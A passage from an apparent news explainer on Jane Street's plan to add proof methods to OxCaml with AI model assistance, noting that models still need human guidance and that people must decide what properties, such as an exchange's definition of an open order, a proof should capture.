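
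Jane Street plans to build such methods into OxCaml and hopes to make proofs as widely useful as types. Programmers might state properties as part of a module's type, or mark which code may change a value to make proofs about it easier. The post gives no results, and the team was still hiring in June.

Minsky added in a footnote that models still needed human guidance to complete a complex proof. A programmer might know why a system works, and the model would help express it in a form the proof tool accepts. This was his firm's experience in June 2026 and may already be out of date, because models are improving quickly. Proofs about trading code involve many details and have to be updated as the program changes every week. Nobody has yet published figures on what this costs with the latest models.

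Even with better provers, people would still have to choose what to prove. A trading firm has to work out for itself what "open order" means at each exchange. An agent can suggest a definition and search the exchange's documents for exceptions, but someone at the firm has to decide whether to trade on that definition. If the exchange later changes how it handles cancellations, the old proof will still pass, so someone has to notice that its definition no longer matches the exchange's rules.
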